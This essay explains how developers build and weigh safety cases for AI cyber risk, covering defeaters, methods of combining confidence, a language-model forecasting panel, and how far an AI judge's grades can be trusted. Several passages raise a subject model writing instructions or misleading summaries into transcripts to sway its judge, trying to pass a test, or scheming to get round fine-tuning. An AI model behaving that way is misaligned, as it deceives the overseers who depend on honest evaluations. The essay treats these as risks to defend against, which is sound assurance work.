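The best-known safety case about cyber risk from AI is a template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. It argues that the model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, which is called an *inability argument*. The Institute points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case, in which a developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them.

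The template consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence is data that supports a claim, and an argument is the step from evidence to a claim or from smaller claims to a larger one.

Goemans and colleagues divide the top claim into two parts. The first is that, even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers more dangerous with known kinds of attack. A developer can support this with test results, for example that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks. If a judge graded the tasks, this part of the case depends on learned evidence. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on detecting them after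 release.

Developers can no longer argue that the strongest models lack dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous security work by Claude Fable 5.1, which would be unnecessary if the model couldn't do it. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that the safeguards work, but it can build the safety case and combine confidence in its parts the same way as in an inability argument.

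*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses invented details to expand the part about new attacks. In this version, the company needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within five, and it shuts the model down within one more. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. A condition of this kind is called a *side-claim*. Evidence has side-claims too. For example, a successful shutdown drill supports the case only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

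A defeater can apply to any of these parts. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, and an *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. In the example, some past attacks stayed undetected for many weeks, which casts doubt on the one-day limit. Executives might also ignore the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure, in which case the drill was not realistic.

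Barrett and colleagues followed the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. The developer first builds an argument in which every step follows logically, then searches for doubts that could undermine it, called defeaters, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported.

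Developers want their own case to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders join the search for defeaters and try to make the case fail. They also suggest using language models in this search, where a bad suggestion would only waste time.

### Two ways of combining confidence

Barrett and colleagues gave the parts of their example the following invented probabilities:

| Part of the argument | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
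|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% |
| No delay between the stages | | 80% |

The *product method* multiplies all seven:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17

The *sum of doubts* adds up the doubts, where the doubt in each part is 1 minus the confidence in it:

confidence ≥ 1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5

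The product method gives 17%, and the sum of doubts gives 0% because a negative result counts as zero. To reach 95% overall with equal confidence in all seven parts, each part needs about 99.3% under either method (the seventh root of 0.95 for the product, 1 − 0.05/7 for the sum of doubts). In a case with 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for claims about how a company will behave in an emergency.

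They write that both methods assume independent parts, but the sum of doubts does not, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Subtracting that sum from one gives a lower limit on confidence however the parts are related, and confidence falls to that limit only if no two parts ever fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. Both make confidence fall with every added claim, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one. But they consider the product right for this example, because each stage presupposes the one before it. For example, the company can't revise its case within five days of detecting an attack if it never detects one.

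Their new method chooses a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. They illustrate it with three claims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims support the larger one | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, relationship unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product of confidences | 61.2% |
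| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| Each covers all the concerns, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each covers all the concerns, with independent errors | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%. The choice of row can matter more than the quality of any single test, yet developers often don't state which row they chose. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that the standard notation for safety cases still treats informally how several supports combine, including how they depend on each other.

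Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some proposed methods give implausible results and said the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. In another study, only one of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods favourably, and 13 viewed them negatively. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check, which would exclude the worst examples.

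Barrett and colleagues agree with them that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. In the example, they assumed that resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence in one claim from 60% to 85%, and so raise the total from 17% to 25%. Resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise the total only to 20%. If both take similar effort, the team should therefore work on detection first, even if neither total is reliable.

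### A panel of language models in place of experts

A real case would need real probabilities, and experts would often have to supply them by judgment. Barrett and colleagues tried the *Delphi method*, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had neither access to human experts nor time to engage them, so they used language models:

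1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each play an expert. There are 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, so some roles appear twice.
2. Each copy estimates the probability of an event. A high temperature makes the answers more varied.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, the copies see the results and answer again, for up to five rounds.
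5. The final figure is a weighted average, with more weight for copies whose answers changed least.

The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the website's forecasters, meaning that they were closer to how often the events happened, even though the forecasters could use more than six months of later news. The panel was also wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

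Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel's estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%. Its estimate for the eighth, that the model would scheme to get round fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

The regress is plain here, because a safety case may depend on one language model's labels while a second language model supplies the confidence in those labels. Barrett and colleagues defend the panel by arguing that anyone can rerun it, inspect the prompts and get similar figures, whereas human experts vary and may not explain themselves. They expect people to make these estimates for now, perhaps with help from models, and think panels could become more useful as models improve. Current models are much better than GPT-4o-mini, so the same panel would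 probably forecast better today.

The validation also deserves some credit because it ended at real events rather than at another model's opinion. But it gives much less support than the safety case needs:

- Getting a similar answer ten times shows that the procedure is repeatable. A biased panel would be repeatable too.
- Fifty copies of one model are not 50 experts. Errors had a correlation of 0.56 among the three leading models in an earlier experiment with judges, and at that correlation 50 forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. Copies of a single model probably share even more errors.
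- Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 35% of the questions had resolved "yes", a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better score to its less extreme probabilities.
- One hundred questions can't validate a confidence of 99.3%. Even if the panel claimed that much confidence on every question, it would have to be right on about 427 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it was wrong no more than 0.7% of the time.

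The defeaters also differ from the Metaculus test questions, which have a closing date and a definite answer. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, so it is unclear what the panel's 69% probability refers to, and nobody will be able to score it later.

### A separate argument for trusting the evidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose a way to justify evidence without first quantifying it. They found that engineers often mixed reasons why a system is safe with reasons for trusting the tests, which made safety cases long and hid their gaps. They therefore divide the case into a *safety argument*, which covers only hazards and how the developer reduces them, and a *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

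*Assurance claim points* connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Each one marks a place where the safety argument asserts something without defending it. The assertion can be a step from smaller claims to a larger one, background information such as a list of hazards, or the use of a piece of evidence. For evidence, the confidence argument must show that the result is trustworthy (free from flaws) and appropriate (relevant to this claim). Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is generally easier to show than appropriateness.

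The confidence argument gives reasons to believe each assertion, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge and explains why they are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because the missing information is unlikely to count against the assertion, or because the rest of the case would still hold if it did. In one example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. This risk is judged acceptable partly because tests of the finished pump would reveal the error.

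*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) argues instead that a separate confidence argument is unnecessary, because confidence in the conclusion follows if a developer has justified every premise and step. That seems logically right, but a separate argument is still practical for judges because one judge may supply evidence for several claims. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether different lines of argument share a weakness, which is easier when the reasons for trusting the judge are in one place.

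### Weighing a result from a judge

Assurance 2.0 adds a test of how much a piece of evidence contributes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, asks whether the evidence can discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure is the logarithm of this ratio:

weight of evidence = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The ratio itself is easier to use, because you multiply the claim's odds by it to get the new odds. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

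Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, again with invented numbers, in which a developer is 98.5% confident that its software is correct before testing and 99.5% confident after it passes. The tests add little because correct software would pass 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time, a ratio of only 3. The weak part is the *test oracle*, which decides whether a test result is right. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test raises the ratio to about 7.5.

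A judge is the test oracle in many AI tests. Suppose that a developer gives a model 300 attack tasks and the judge flags none of the transcripts as real help to an attacker. To keep the sums simple, the model helps on 0.2% of tasks if the safety claim is true and on 2% if it is false, and the judge never raises a false alarm. The last column starts from even odds:

| Judge | Chance of no flags if the claim is true | Chance of no flags if it is false | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
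|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80% | 62% | 0.8% | 78 | 99% |
| Sensitivity of 20% | 89% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Sensitivity of 80%, but a 10% chance of a fault that stops all flags | 66% | 11% | 6 | 86% |

The last row shows how a possible fault limits the evidence. There is a 10% chance that the judge flags nothing, however unsafe the model is, so the ratio can never exceed 10. More transcripts wouldn't help and could weaken the evidence. With 3,000 tasks, a working judge should flag about five transcripts even if the claim is true. If it flagged none, a fault would be the most likely explanation, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

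Mixing known harmful transcripts into the test would reveal this fault, but it would not reveal a fault that affects only the kind of transcript the subject model produces.

### A confidence argument for the judge

For the 300 tasks, a developer could attach a confidence argument with four sub-claims at the point where the judge's result enters the safety case:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Possible answer |
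|---|---|---|---|
| The judge configuration was frozen before validation and stayed the same | Records of the model version, prompt, rubric, threshold and sampling settings | The provider changed the model without changing its name | Use a stored copy of an open model, or repeat the validation on the day of the test |
| The developer measured sensitivity on similar material | Expert labels for harmful transcripts from similar models and tasks | Experts wrote the harmful examples, which are more obvious than the subject model's own | Have experts read a random sample of transcripts that the judge passed |
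| The subject model could not affect the judge | Separate machines, and scoring code that the subject model never edited | The judge has to read the subject model's text, which may contain instructions or a misleading summary | Add such text to transcripts known to be harmful and see whether the judge still flags them |
| The judge's errors are independent of those in the other evidence | Experts ran their own tests without seeing the judge's results | The experts used the judge to decide which transcripts to read | Give the experts a random sample |

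The provider's silent update is an undermining defeater, because it casts doubt on the quality of the result. The overly obvious examples are an undercutting defeater, because the measured sensitivity may be accurate but have little bearing on this test. If an expert found one harmful transcript that the judge had passed, that would rebut a claim that the model never helps an attacker, but not a claim that it helps on fewer than 1% of tasks.

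The sub-claim about the subject model's influence is probably the hardest to establish. Running the model and the scoring code on separate machines stops the model from changing the code, but the judge still has to read the transcript, and the model could use what it writes there to influence the grade. The proposed check covers only the tricks the tester thought of. If the model might be trying to pass the test, this doubt is serious enough to require evidence that doesn't depend on the judge.

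Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims. The chance that all four hold is 81% if they are independent and at least 80% even if they are not. If the failure of any one would produce a reassuring result no matter how dangerous the model was, the ratio for the judge's evidence could not exceed about 5.

The developer should include the sampling error and the corrected score in the safety claim itself, for example by stating that the rate of real help is below 1%. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this where possible, because the argument can then justify the number directly. The confidence argument covers doubts that the correction formula leaves out, such as those raised by an update to the judge.

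The safety case also has to stay valid after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends claim points to a system in use by marking where a case depends on how people operate the system. If the judge later monitors the released model, each update to either model would reopen the sub-claims about configuration and sensitivity.

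### Two sources that share a judge

Suppose a claim has two sources of evidence, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that both mislead is:

P(both mislead) = P(A misleads) × P(B misleads if A does)

If the sources are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If both depend on the same judge, B may mislead whenever A does. The chance can then be as high as 0.10 × 1, or 10%, in which case the second source would add nothing. Using different judges helps only partly. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three leading models mentioned above, the chance would be about 6%.

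A shared judge is easy to overlook. A developer might report a low success rate for automated attacks and a high refusal rate on plain requests as two separate results, even though one judge labeled both sets of answers. Judges from the subject model's own family may also share blind spots with that model and with each other.

Dependence isn't always harmful. It reduces confidence when either source would be enough, but it can raise confidence when the case needs both parts to hold. The table assumes 90% confidence in each part:

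| | Independent | Always right or wrong together | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Both parts are necessary | 81% | 90% | 80% |

Barrett and colleagues suggest that monitoring, revision and shutdown might share a budget and a team. If so, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and multiplying the confidence in each would understate confidence in the whole.

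Developers are rarely sure whether two sources of evidence are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test that gives 95% confidence and a code analysis that gives 90%. If the errors in the two sources are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this figure by a 90% chance that the sources are diverse enough and get 89.5%.

This seems too harsh, because it is lower than the 95% from the test alone. By their own rule for overlapping sources, confidence should stay at 95% or more even if the sources are not independent. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Their caution would be right if the side-claim also covered faults that could make both sources worthless, such as testing the wrong version of the software.

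### Discounting, adding to or barring learned evidence

Assurance 2.0 lets assessors discount evidence by multiplying confidence by a factor they choose. Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes assessments hard to compare, so they want explicit rules or at least a written justification. A fixed discount for all learned evidence would be an explicit rule, but it would discount a well-tested judge's results as much as an untested one's. Weak results could also still add up to a strong conclusion. If a reader took ten results as independent and each doubled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024, even if one faulty judge had produced all ten.

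A developer can instead require a different kind of evidence alongside the judge's. Hawkins and colleagues list an independent source of evidence as one remedy for a gap in knowledge, and Barrett and colleagues suggest combining sources that rely on different mechanisms. The FDA's draft guidance also allows this.

In the example with the 10% chance of a fault, suppose experts also read the transcripts of 150 new attack tasks and find that the model gave no real help. If they miss nothing, this result has a ratio of about 15. Combined with the judge's ratio of 6, it raises confidence from 86% to about 99%.

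The obvious objection to this option is the expert time it requires. The experts needed only 150 transcripts because rates of 0.2% and 2% are far apart and fairly high. To distinguish 0.02% from 0.2% equally well, they would have to read about 1,500. Experts also make mistakes, and the judge may make the same ones if the developer trained it on their labels. Even so, this option adds information that doesn't come from the judge.

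The strictest option is to bar learned evidence from the highest-stakes claims. This would follow from the view in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that calibration can't remove the circularity. Bloomfield and Rushby have a broader concern about numerical confidence in general, and according to Barrett and colleagues, they advise using it mainly for less critical systems.

A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby quote shows why the stakes matter:

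overall risk = P(case is right) × risk if right + P(case is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% if the safety case is right and 5% if it is wrong, and the developer is 95% confident in the case. The overall risk is 0.095% + 0.25%, or about 0.35%. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the chance that the case is wrong. Better test scores would reduce this risk very little if the doubt about the judge stayed the same.

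Under a complete ban, people would miss rare failures that a judge might find, because they can read only a small share of the transcripts. A narrower rule would let the developer use the judge to search for evidence against a high-stakes claim, but would not let a lack of flagged transcripts count in the claim's favour. If the judge flags a transcript and an expert confirms that it contains a working attack, the transcript counts against the claim however unreliable the judge is. The developer would still need experts, fixed tests or other direct checks to support the claim.
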